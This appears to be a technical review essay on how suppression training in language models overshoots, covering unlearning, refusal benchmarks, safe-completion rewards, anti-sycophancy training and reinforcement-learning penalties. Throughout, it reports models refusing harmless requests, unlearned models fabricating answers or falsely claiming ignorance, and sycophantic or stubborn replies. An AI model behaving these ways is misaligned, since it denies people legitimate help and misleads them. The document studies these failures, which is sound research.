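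A language model has far more than two features, and its developer doesn't know which ones its refusals will come to depend on. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. Two prompts asked for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One read like a technical specification, and o3 answered with numbers and a list of components. The other began by asking how to light the material, and o3 refused in one sentence. If the decision to refuse should depend on the information requested, one of these replies must be wrong.

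### "I don't know" as a replacement answer

In unlearning, "I don't know" serves as the refusal. In the TOFU experiments of Zhang and colleagues, models trained to give this answer, by imitation or with DPO, tended to give it or something similar to commonsense questions too. In the samples they show, models trained using NPO with a retain loss answered such questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider the unnecessary "I don't know" answers tolerable for a developer who only wants to prevent certain outputs, but not for one who wants the model to match its baseline.

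The retain set may explain part of this. It consisted of questions about other fictitious authors, so the training data never contrasted a forgotten author with an ordinary fact about the world. "I don't know" also fits any question, which makes it easy to learn as a general habit.

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, likewise report that template answers of this kind often make a model forget material it should retain. Their examples show that over-suppression can produce a wrong answer instead of a refusal. When they asked about a retained author from Santiago named Jaime Vasquez, a model trained on plausible alternative answers called him Luis Marcelo Garcia, and a model trained with NPO called him Alejandro Escobedo.

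Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested whether unlearned models admit what they no longer know. They define an honest unlearned model as one that keeps its other knowledge, says it doesn't know the forgotten material, and maintains that answer when a user asks again. They evaluated nine methods on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random vector. The table shows what happened to Zephyr-7B's other abilities. The middle column counts correct answers to a fixed set of questions about the world.

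| Method | MMLU | World-knowledge answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99% |
| "I don't know" training | 57.5 | 1,502 | 27% |
| RMU | 57.5 | 1,597 | 98% |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95% |
| NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0% |

The model trained with NPO collapsed. Gu and colleagues attribute this to an unbounded loss, but NPO's loss is bounded, so the damage may instead have occurred before the gradient faded. Training on "I don't know" did much less harm to general knowledge. It made Zephyr follow instructions on commonsense questions far less often, but a second model, with eight billion parameters, still followed them every time.

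"I don't know" training also failed to remove the hazardous knowledge. In the second model, accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions fell only from 71.1 to 70.7 percent. The model declined 15 percent of the open-ended questions, but when the researchers asked if it was sure, it maintained only about a third of those refusals. A developer could therefore end up with a model that answers "I don't know" to harmless questions while retaining the hazardous knowledge.

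Some models appeared to admit ignorance only because of the test's layout. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E to each multiple-choice question, and the second model chose it 71.0 percent of the time after NPO. They then replaced that text with a sentence about liking the weather in California, and the model still chose option E 71.1 percent of the time, because it had learned to avoid the first four positions. When they shuffled the options, NPO's rates were 19 percent for "I don't know" and 18 percent for the irrelevant sentence, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

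RMU removed the knowledge without much damage elsewhere, but the resulting model declined only 1.4 percent of open-ended questions about it. When the model no longer knew something, it often made up an answer, such as a false description of the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx. Adding "I don't know" training after RMU raised the share of questions declined to 63 percent, but only 26 percent were still declined after one follow-up. The paper's own method, ReVa, instead moves the activations toward their pattern when the model declines to answer. With ReVa, the model declined 61 percent of questions, and 45 percent were still declined after the follow-up. In a longer test, the share it declined fell from 64 percent in the first round to 25 percent in the fifth.

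This standard of honesty conflicts with the TOFU baseline, because a retain model rarely declines to answer. A developer who wants users to know that something is missing still has reason to train the model to say "I don't know", but then has to keep it from giving that response to questions it can still answer.

### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterward. They used three methods to make Mistral-7B forget 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and stopped each once the model gave no harmful replies. They also tested a published version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU.

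Their "adjacent" questions use keywords from the forget set in harmless ways. If a harmful sample describes mixing the ingredients of a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. Their "latent" questions could be about anything. To find them, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, with 1 typically meaning gibberish or an incomplete reply. The LLMU method in the table combines gradient ascent, training on retained text, and random answers to the harmful prompts.

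| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Latent questions scoring 1 | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 | 57.4 |

Before unlearning, none of the adjacent questions and at most 1 percent of the latent questions scored 1. The latent figures don't estimate how often users would encounter a failure, because the search kept only questions on which the unlearned model had failed. The adjacent questions are a fairer sample, since their wording didn't depend on the model being tested. The NPO model still failed on almost a third of them, while its MMLU score stayed the same. The RMU model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

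Saturation seems to have helped, since NPO failed on fewer than half as many adjacent questions as gradient ascent with a KL term. But the two methods also used different retain losses and learning rates, so saturation may not explain the whole difference.

The retain data protected the abilities it covered. The three methods tested on Mistral used questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as retain data, and scores on that test rose after unlearning. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes images and text. The researchers used unsafe questions about images as the forget set and ordinary science questions as the retain set. They then took harmless patterns from the unsafe answers, such as step-by-step instructions, and built new tasks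 about safe subjects around them. After RMU, the quality of the model's answers on these tasks dropped by more than 79 percent, although its general benchmark scores fell only modestly.

### From refusal benchmarks to safe completions

For refusals, researchers have tested over-suppression directly since 2023, when Röttger and colleagues released XSTest. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The share of safe prompts that a model refuses is its over-refusal rate. OR-Bench later applied the idea on a larger scale. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and counts evasive answers as refusals.

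These older tests no longer distinguish well between the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models thousands of prompts from public test suites and found little room for improvement on the classic over-refusal sets. A low refusal rate can also mean that a model complies with everything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, therefore includes a separate set of 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time.

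OpenAI responded to the brittleness of refusal training by changing what it rewards. Its older training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. In the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe, graders score the reply itself for safety s and helpfulness h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h · s.

Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives or explaining a refusal well. For a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses, a full answer might have helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0.2, a general overview h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rewards, h × s, are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the overview earns the most. For a harmless question, a full answer earns 1 and a bare refusal still earns 0.1. Refusing without explanation therefore scores poorly on both questions, whereas under the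 older training it could be the correct response.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when it was clearly benign or malicious. The researchers also rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1. The safe-completion model scored more than a point higher than the other model on malicious prompts, where it offered safe alternatives, but only slightly higher on benign ones. Most of the improvement in helpfulness therefore came from better ways of declining, and less of it came from answering harmless requests more fully.

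Human reviewers agreed with the overall result. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, which included harmless look-alikes, the safe-completion model was equally safe and about half a point more helpful. This average doesn't show how much of the gain came from the look-alikes.

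The approach has since spread, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still groups its safety tests under "Safe Completions", with a separate part for models acting as agents.

Anthropic reports that its strongest recent Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and handles harmful requests safely. On cybersecurity requests in the coding tool Claude Code, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

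Safeguards added outside the model's training can also cause refusals. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are configurations of one model, and Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how such restrictions affected outside tests of Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the system fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, on about 8 percent of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A low over-refusal rate for the model therefore doesn't guarantee that the product will answer harmless requests.

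### Contrasting data or a different loss

If over-suppression comes from a rule that extends too far, the natural way to fix it is to show the model where the rule should stop. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning by including harmless prompts, on which the model's reward is the average of its scores for helpfulness and for not refusing. On this view, the choice of examples matters more than whether the loss saturates. The toy model supports this in part, since it still refused a harmless question 88 percent of the time when trained with a saturating loss but without the contrasting request.

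Ko and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on the LLMU model, fine-tuning it on the harmless questions it had failed, but it didn't work well. With cross-entropy loss, the share of adjacent questions scoring 1 fell from 38.5 percent to zero, but 10 percent of the replies to harmful prompts became harmful again, and a new search found latent questions on which 65.5 percent of the answers scored 1. With a KL loss, only 15 percent of the answers to latent questions scored 1, but 90 percent of the replies to harmful prompts were harmful, so the training had largely undone the unlearning.

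They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent questions scoring 1 was 8, 65 and 28 percent, and the share of newly found latent questions scoring 1 never fell below 87 percent. Each round protected the added questions somewhat, but new failures appeared elsewhere. LLMU contains gradient ascent, which overrode the harmless example in the toy model, so these results may reflect the loss as much as the data. Repeating the rounds with NPO would help separate the two effects.

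You et al. had more success with contrasting examples made from the forget set. They masked the content words in each harmful text and replaced the image with a blank one, then trained the model to predict the remaining words, such as the "how to make" in a request for instructions. These examples keep the ordinary phrasing but leave out the harmful subject. They also filtered common patterns out of the activations before computing the forget loss, so that suppression would affect mainly the content. The combination restored more than 98 percent of the original answer quality on the adjacent tasks, and none of the harmful test prompts succeeded. Because the method changes both the data and the forget loss, its success doesn't favor either explanation.

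The evidence so far fits the view that contrasting examples teach the model which requests it should still answer, and that a training signal that fades as the behavior becomes rarer makes it easier for those examples to keep their effect. Results on safe completions suggest that the choice of target also matters, since the two models in OpenAI's controlled comparison had the same amount of safety training but differed in which replies it favored. A direct test would train the same model with and without contrasting requests, under both a saturating and a non-saturating loss, and measure refusals on harmless requests that appear in neither training set.

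## Avoiding a behavior versus doing the opposite

A model trained not to flatter users may learn to disagree with them even when they are right. Whether this counts as an anti-behavior depends on the baseline, which is how the model would behave if it had never learned to flatter. If the baseline would confirm a user's correct sum and the trained model disputes it, training has done more than remove the flattery. Detecting this requires testing the model on cases where agreement is appropriate. Tests that use only mistaken users can't reveal the problem, because a model that disagrees with everyone gets a perfect score on them.

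### Measuring agreement where it is appropriate

For a question with a known answer, the effect of a user's suggestion is

influence = P(model answers X when the user proposes X) − P(model answers X when the user proposes nothing).

A positive influence means that the model defers to the user to some degree, and zero means that it ignores the suggestion. If the influence is negative, the model does the opposite of deferring and becomes less likely to give an answer when the user proposes it. A model also has a weaker form of anti-behavior, which could reasonably be called stubbornness, if correct suggestions influence it less than they would influence the baseline.

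Stubbornness and opposition need to be tested with different questions. Suppose a model answers a sum correctly 98 percent of the time on its own. A correct suggestion can raise that rate by at most two points, so the question is a poor test of stubbornness, but a drop to 60 percent would clearly reveal opposition. If the model almost always gets a question wrong on its own, a correct suggestion can raise the rate a lot but can hardly lower it, so the question can reveal stubbornness but not opposition.

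Personal advice has no reference answers, so *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) uses human judgments as the standard. The method has a model simulate the people a user's conduct would affect, then trains the model to prefer replies that all of them would accept. The loss is DPO plus a cross-entropy term on the preferred reply. On general requests for advice, the target is for the model to endorse users' actions as often as human advisers do. Training reduced the average gap between the two endorsement rates from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

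They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Training cut the rate at which the models cleared blameworthy users from 75.0 to 34.1 percent. But their main model, Qwen3-8B, also blamed more of the users whom the forum had cleared, which is the error an anti-behavior would produce. In a second test, each side of a conflict told its own version. The model mistakenly cleared both narrators about as often as it mistakenly blamed both, so it had no general bias toward criticism.

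A model can also avoid endorsing users by not taking a side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one version to prefer neutral replies, and it took an explicit position on 0.6 percent of statements announcing harmful actions, compared with 15.7 percent before training. It still often validated the user's feelings and accepted their account of events. The endorsement rate excludes neutral replies, so it needs to be read together with how often the model takes a position.

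### The argument from continued pressure

There is a simple argument that non-saturating objectives cause anti-behaviors:

1. The training pressure continues after the unwanted behavior is gone.
2. The loss can then improve further only by strengthening whatever opposes the behavior.
3. What training strengthens also acts in other situations, including those where the behavior was appropriate.

A toy model shows both the appeal of the argument and a problem with it. The model agrees with a user's claim with probability σ(b + s − o), where b is −2 for false claims and +2 for true ones, and s and o are the strengths of its tendencies to flatter and to oppose users. Neither strength can fall below zero, and both are zero in the baseline. The flattering model starts with s = 4 and o = 0, so it agrees with 88 percent of false claims and almost all true ones. The table shows the result of 200 training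 steps of size 0.1. When training includes true claims, the model learns to imitate agreement with them.

| Claims in training | Loss on false claims | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Final s | Final o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no training | – | 12% | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| False only | Imitation of disagreement | 3% | 61% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| False only | Gradient ascent on agreement | under 1% | under 1% | 0 | 16 |
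| False and true | Imitation of disagreement | 12% | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| False and true | Gradient ascent on agreement | under 1% | 6% | 0 | 4.7 |

As the argument predicts, gradient ascent on false claims eliminates the flattery after about 80 steps, then increases opposition for the rest of training. But imitation, whose gradient fades, also increases opposition and lowers agreement with true claims to 61 percent. Raising o reduces the loss as well as lowering s, so training does both from the first step. The second premise is therefore wrong about the timing, at least in this model, and a saturating loss limits the opposition but doesn't prevent it.

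A model trained by imitation on both kinds of claim behaves exactly like the baseline, but it still has both the flattery and the opposition, which cancel out. In a new situation that triggered only the opposition, this model would agree with just half of all true claims. A model that matches the baseline on the tested prompts therefore may not match it elsewhere.

### Evidence for each premise

Researchers have observed this continued pressure directly in unlearning. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* reports that under gradient ascent, the margin between the unwanted token and its strongest competitor fell toward minus infinity. *BLADE* similarly argues that without a cutoff, losses that maximize entropy keep changing predictions that are already almost uniform, which needlessly disturbs representations the model uses for other text.

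It is less clear whether this pressure produces the opposite behavior. Gradient ascent often makes a model collapse into gibberish instead. A retain loss can also balance the pressure before the behavior disappears. The anti-sycophancy studies discussed below use imitation, DPO or reinforcement learning, not gradient ascent, so they can't confirm that unending pressure causes a model to do the opposite.

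The closest evidence on the second premise concerns toxic language. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) identified the 256 neurons in each model whose outputs aligned best with a direction representing toxicity. The researchers then gave these neurons the activations they had after DPO and left the rest of the original model unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the reduction must have come from other parts of the model, which could be components that oppose toxicity or many weaker sources of it. The experiment also didn't compare early and late training, so whether opposition takes over once the behavior is gone remains untested.

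Steering tests the third premise most directly. A steering vector has the same length however rarely the model agrees, so it resembles a push that doesn't fade. The vector toward disagreement that Buchan used reduced agreement with established facts from 96 percent without steering to 78 percent at strength 1 and 72 percent at strength 2.

Buchan also applied the vector under a neutral prompt. Without steering, the model agreed with only 5 percent of opinions under this prompt on the topics that had drawn out its sycophancy, compared with 93 percent under the original prompt. There was almost no sycophancy to remove, but the vector still cut agreement with established facts from 100 to 70 percent. This is very close to what the argument predicts. The main objection is that the vector was built as a general direction toward disagreement, whereas training might find a narrower change. The test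 also used only one model, with eight billion parameters.

Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting indirectly supports the link between pressure and generalization. In this technique, the training prompt explicitly asks for an undesired behavior that the training data contains. The researchers propose that a model that already follows the request is under less pressure to make the behavior part of its general character. Prompts that drew out more of the behavior before training tended to work better, though some worked on a base model without drawing it out at all. But the technique concerns how models learn a behavior, and suppression may work differently.

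### Fine-tuned models that resist corrections

The over-correction test in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* is the best-known evidence of an anti-behavior after training. In this test, a simulated user hesitantly offered the correct answer to questions that a model had got wrong. The ranges below compare the results with how the same methods handled users' mistakes, across LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to one prompt against each other.

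| Method | Valid corrections accepted | Correct answers when the user states an error |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | not reported | 7–12% |
| Prompting to think step by step | 60.9–75.2% | 4–9% |
| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data | 27.4–46.7% | 20–24% |
| GRPO | 35.9–50.2% | 28–37% |

The fine-tuned models accepted fewer than half of the valid corrections and still gave wrong answers to about four in five questions where the user stated an error. Fine-tuning made them modestly better at resisting users' errors but seems to have made them much less open to valid corrections, although the size of that loss is uncertain without a figure for the models without fine-tuning.

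The result also doesn't show that the models did the opposite of flattery. The models had initially answered every question wrongly, so a model that ignored users would have accepted almost none of the corrections. The models accepted 27 to 47 percent, so the suggestions still moved them toward the suggested answers. The fine-tuned models look stubborn, but the test couldn't have detected opposition.

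*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) separates two reasons for changing an answer. Unsupported yielding means abandoning a correct answer because a user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer after seeing a reference note that supports the right one. In the paper's two-turn test, the model answers a question and then receives either the user's challenge or the note. Another condition presents the note's content as the user's own opinion.

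Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B yielded on 71 percent of the questions it had answered correctly and updated on 61 percent of those it had answered wrongly. When the same evidence came as the user's opinion, it updated on only 54 percent. The other three models also updated less when the user was the source.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO to keep correct answers under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. Some of these drops were as small as about one point, but one was 54 points, for Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, a set of true-or-false claims. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1 in percentage points, first in yielding and then in updating on a reference note. A successful intervention would make the first number negative and the second positive.

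| Questions | DPO, pressure examples only | Imitation, pressure examples only | DPO, pressure and evidence examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 / +0.1 | −34.4 / −1.7 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | −41.9 / +9.6 | −29.7 / +1.3 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 / −53.7 | −10.5 / −9.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA (math problems) | −25.9 / −18.3 | +5.5 / +1.1 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

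On PopQA, the model became both firmer and more responsive to evidence, although it was trained only for firmness. The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable. Qwen3-8B rarely yielded before training. DPO made it yield more on all four datasets, while training it to imitate the same preferred replies made it yield less on three. Likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred reply as well as the rejected one, could explain this, but Ma and colleagues didn't test for it.

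### Do yielding and updating share a mechanism?

If the model uses the same components to yield and to update, training against one behavior will tend to weaken the other. Ma and colleagues looked for such components by scoring neurons and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, on how much each contributed to a change of answer. On TruthfulQA, the 50 highest-scoring neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. The corresponding sets of 50 attention heads shared 26 to 35. Two random sets of 50 neurons would almost never overlap.

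They also computed the average direction in which each kind of message moved the model's activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and datasets. This measure is harder to interpret because both directions come from comparing a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that has none, so some of the similarity may reflect the presence of any follow-up. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, first found a similarity of 0.785 between directions for caving in and self-correction, then withdrew the measurement because randomly shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

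Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the model and measured the result. The anti-sycophancy prompts described earlier made models follow both users and reliable sources less often. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 across prompts in frontier models and 0.90 across prompts and steering in open models.

Shapira and colleagues then set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models. They selected the weights using only examples of sycophancy and ordinary replies that they wanted to preserve. Sycophancy fell, including on new datasets and under new kinds of pressure, and general abilities stayed about the same. But the models also accepted fewer useful corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. When they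 repeated the sycophancy selection with new samples, 70 to 85 percent were the same, so the weights selected for sycophancy and for reliable sources are related but far from identical.

Zeroing weights removes parts of a mechanism and adds nothing. If a removed part supported both warranted and unwarranted agreement, the model can lose warranted agreement without learning to oppose. Finding that a trained model rejects good corrections is therefore weak evidence for the second premise of the argument from continued pressure.

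Lee argues that the shared tendency is partly an effect of cutting replies short. In that study, a user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without offering evidence. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to respond, it abandoned 8.4 percent of its correct answers and fixed 12.3 percent of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 percent and fixed 43.2 percent. A classifier trained to recognize upcoming self-corrections from the model's activations helped predict when the model would abandon a correct answer, but only when replies were short.

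Lee gives a formula for whether such pushback helps overall. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it fixes and k the share of right answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

With full replies, Qwen3-4B was right 66 percent of the time before pushback (a = 0.66). After pushback, it corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong answers (c = 0.432) and abandoned 13.6 percent of its right ones (k = 0.136), so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model trained never to change its answer would appear free of sycophancy but would lose that gain. Steering came close to producing such a model at one setting, where it reduced the abandonment of right answers from 6.1 percent to zero and the correction of wrong ones from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. But Lee ran that test without giving the model room to reason, so it doesn't show whether steering would suppress corrections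 as much with full replies.

Ma and colleagues also found that updating and yielding could be partly separated. When they removed the shared part of their two steering directions, the number of settings that improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The mechanisms are evidently entangled, but it seems too early to conclude that training can't separate them.

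### The target and the missing cases

The fine-tuning results count against the view that non-saturating losses cause anti-behaviors. Imitation saturates on its examples, yet fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data gave the lowest acceptance of valid corrections in the 2025 study. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, imitating firm replies reduced yielding in 13 combinations and worsened updating in 9 of them, almost the same proportion as DPO. For Llama-3.2-3B on EX-FEVER, imitation reduced updating on a reference note by 30 points, while DPO reduced it by 18.

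A more likely cause, as with over-refusal, is the choice of target combined with a lack of contrast cases, such as examples where the user is right. If the user is wrong and the reply disagrees in every training example, "disagree with users" fits the data as well as "disagree with false claims."

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balances its DPO data to stop the model from collapsing to "always disagree." Each trivia question produces two preference pairs. In one, the user proposes a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it. In the other, the user proposes the right answer and the preferred reply agrees. The precaution is sensible, but the experiment compares balanced training only with randomly shuffled preferences and an untrained model, so it doesn't measure how much the balance helps.

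Ma and colleagues' joint training is a partial test because it adds examples where the model should accept evidence. For Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, it turned a 54-point loss of updating into a gain of about one point and kept most of the reduction in yielding. For Llama-3.2 on the same dataset, it made the loss of updating worse, from 18 points to 24. On AQuA, joint training made Llama-3.1 yield more, possibly because its joint data had 875 examples of updating and only 336 of resisting pressure. Contrast cases can help a great deal, but their proportions probably matter, and they may not be enough where the two behaviors share many components.

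The training target itself can also make a model stubborn. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* trains a model to answer as if the user had stated no preference, which in effect sets the target influence of that preference to zero. A model that meets this target perfectly may be more stubborn than a baseline in which the preference has a positive influence.

### An experiment that varies only saturation

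None of these anti-sycophancy studies varies whether the loss saturates while keeping everything else the same. DPO and imitation differ in whether they use the rejected reply, and reinforcement learning also changes which text the model trains on. Wang and colleagues came closer by comparing ordinary and weighted gradient ascent, but they measured the forgetting of facts and did not look for an opposite behavior. The claim that non-saturating losses cause anti-behaviors therefore has not been tested directly.

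A suitable experiment would start by planting the flattery, much as TOFU plants facts about invented authors. Researchers would train one copy of a model on conversations in which the assistant endorses users' false claims, and another copy on the same conversations with honest replies. The second copy would serve as the baseline. They would then train the flattering copy to stop, using a loss on the single token that gives its verdict. The push on that token's logit would be

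p^α · (1 − p),

where p is the probability of wrongly agreeing. This is weighted gradient ascent with the weight held constant, so α = 0 gives plain gradient ascent and larger values make the push fade sooner. At p = 0.01, the push is 0.99 for α = 0, about 0.1 for α = 0.5 and 0.01 for α = 1. The examples, the unwanted token and the retain loss would be identical in every run. Plain gradient descent would be a better choice than AdamW, which can cancel part of the fading.

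*BLADE* suggests a useful comparison between versions of the same loss with and without a point where the gradient becomes exactly zero. Another arm of the experiment could target the baseline's distribution. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) proposes a method that removes unwanted outputs while keeping the new distribution close to the original. Its stated reason is that existing losses for negative examples lower probabilities without controlling the resulting distribution.

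The researchers would need to run every arm with and without examples in which the user is correct. The tests would cover correct and incorrect suggestions, on questions the model can answer alone and on questions it can't. They would use new topics and allow enough room for full replies. Reference notes would show whether the model still responds to evidence. The researchers would also have to check that replies remain coherent, so that they don't mistake collapse for opposition.

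They should compare the runs both after the same number of steps and at the same rate of agreement with mistaken users. If the argument from continued pressure is right, agreement with correct users will keep falling under α = 0 after agreement with mistaken users has reached the baseline, and will eventually drop below the rate at which the model gives the same answer unprompted. With larger values of α, it should level off earlier. If the runs look alike whenever their rates of agreement with mistaken users match, saturation matters only because it limits how far training goes, and stopping early would work as well. If agreement with correct users falls about equally for every α without the contrast cases and recovers for every α with them, the training examples caused the drop and the shape of the loss hardly matters.

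## Penalties in reinforcement learning

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on replies it has just written, so a penalty applies only to behavior the model still shows. As the behavior becomes rarer, fewer replies are penalized and the average pressure against it weakens. A fixed penalty is therefore a saturating objective. The pressure weakens more slowly when the algorithm normalizes rewards within groups of replies, and it may not weaken at all when training reuses old replies or penalizes a score instead of occurrences of the behavior.

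### A fixed penalty on fresh replies

Suppose the first word of a reply decides whether the reply flatters the user, and the model chooses the flattering word with probability p. The developer gives each flattering reply a reward of −1 and every other reply a reward of 0. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, multiplies the gradient of each reply's log-probability by the reply's reward. A flattering reply then lowers the logit of the flattering word by 1 − p times the step size, exactly as gradient ascent would, and the other replies change nothing. Flattering replies make up a share p of the sample, so the expected push is

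p · (1 − p).

For small p, the expected push is nearly the same as in unlikelihood training, so suppression slows down in the same way. The push is also weak when p is close to 1. If a model flatters 99.9 percent of the time, the expected push is 0.001.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same product in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, but it appears in the gradient of each sampled token because they differentiate the token's probability rather than its logarithm. Under REINFORCE, the factor p comes from the sampling, so a rare flattering reply still gets a push of almost full strength when it appears. If p is one in a million and each training step uses 8,192 replies, the number used in their experiments, a flattering reply appears about once every 122 steps. The average push is therefore tiny, although each update that contains a flattering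 reply is large.

A fading penalty doesn't guarantee that some of the behavior survives. In the earlier example of a token that also occurs in retained text, a saturating loss settled above zero because the retained text pulled the token up with a steady force. In on-policy training, a reward for the behavior fades just as the penalty does. If users' approval adds b to the reward of a flattering reply and the penalty subtracts c, the expected change in the logit is proportional to

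p · (1 − p) · (b − c).

Flattery dies out if c is larger than b and takes over if b is larger. There is no balance in between, so a developer who sets the penalty slightly too low gets more flattery than before.

The probability p also depends on the prompt. If the training prompts rarely elicit the behavior, the penalty has almost no effect, even though the behavior may be common on prompts that users write later. The training curve looks the same as it would if the behavior were rare on all prompts.

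### Learning from punishment alone

Zhu and colleagues tested what a model learns if training only punishes it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. One version used only the correct solutions and another used only the incorrect ones. They compared both with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much one batch of replies can change the model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems.

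| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Penalizing incorrect solutions alone raised accuracy on a single attempt almost as much as the complete algorithms did, and it preserved the model's ability to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Rewarding correct solutions alone lowered the 256-attempt score on MATH by nearly six points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable because the test has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is only two problems.

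Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the way each step against a wrong token shifts probability toward alternatives that were already plausible. The entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to its starting value, whereas it dropped quickly under training on correct solutions. Earlier calculations showed, however, that a step against a rare token concentrates probability on the most likely token. Such steps are uncommon with on-policy sampling because the model seldom generates rare tokens. Zhu and colleagues also point out that updates on a problem end once the model stops getting it wrong, which protects what it has already learned.

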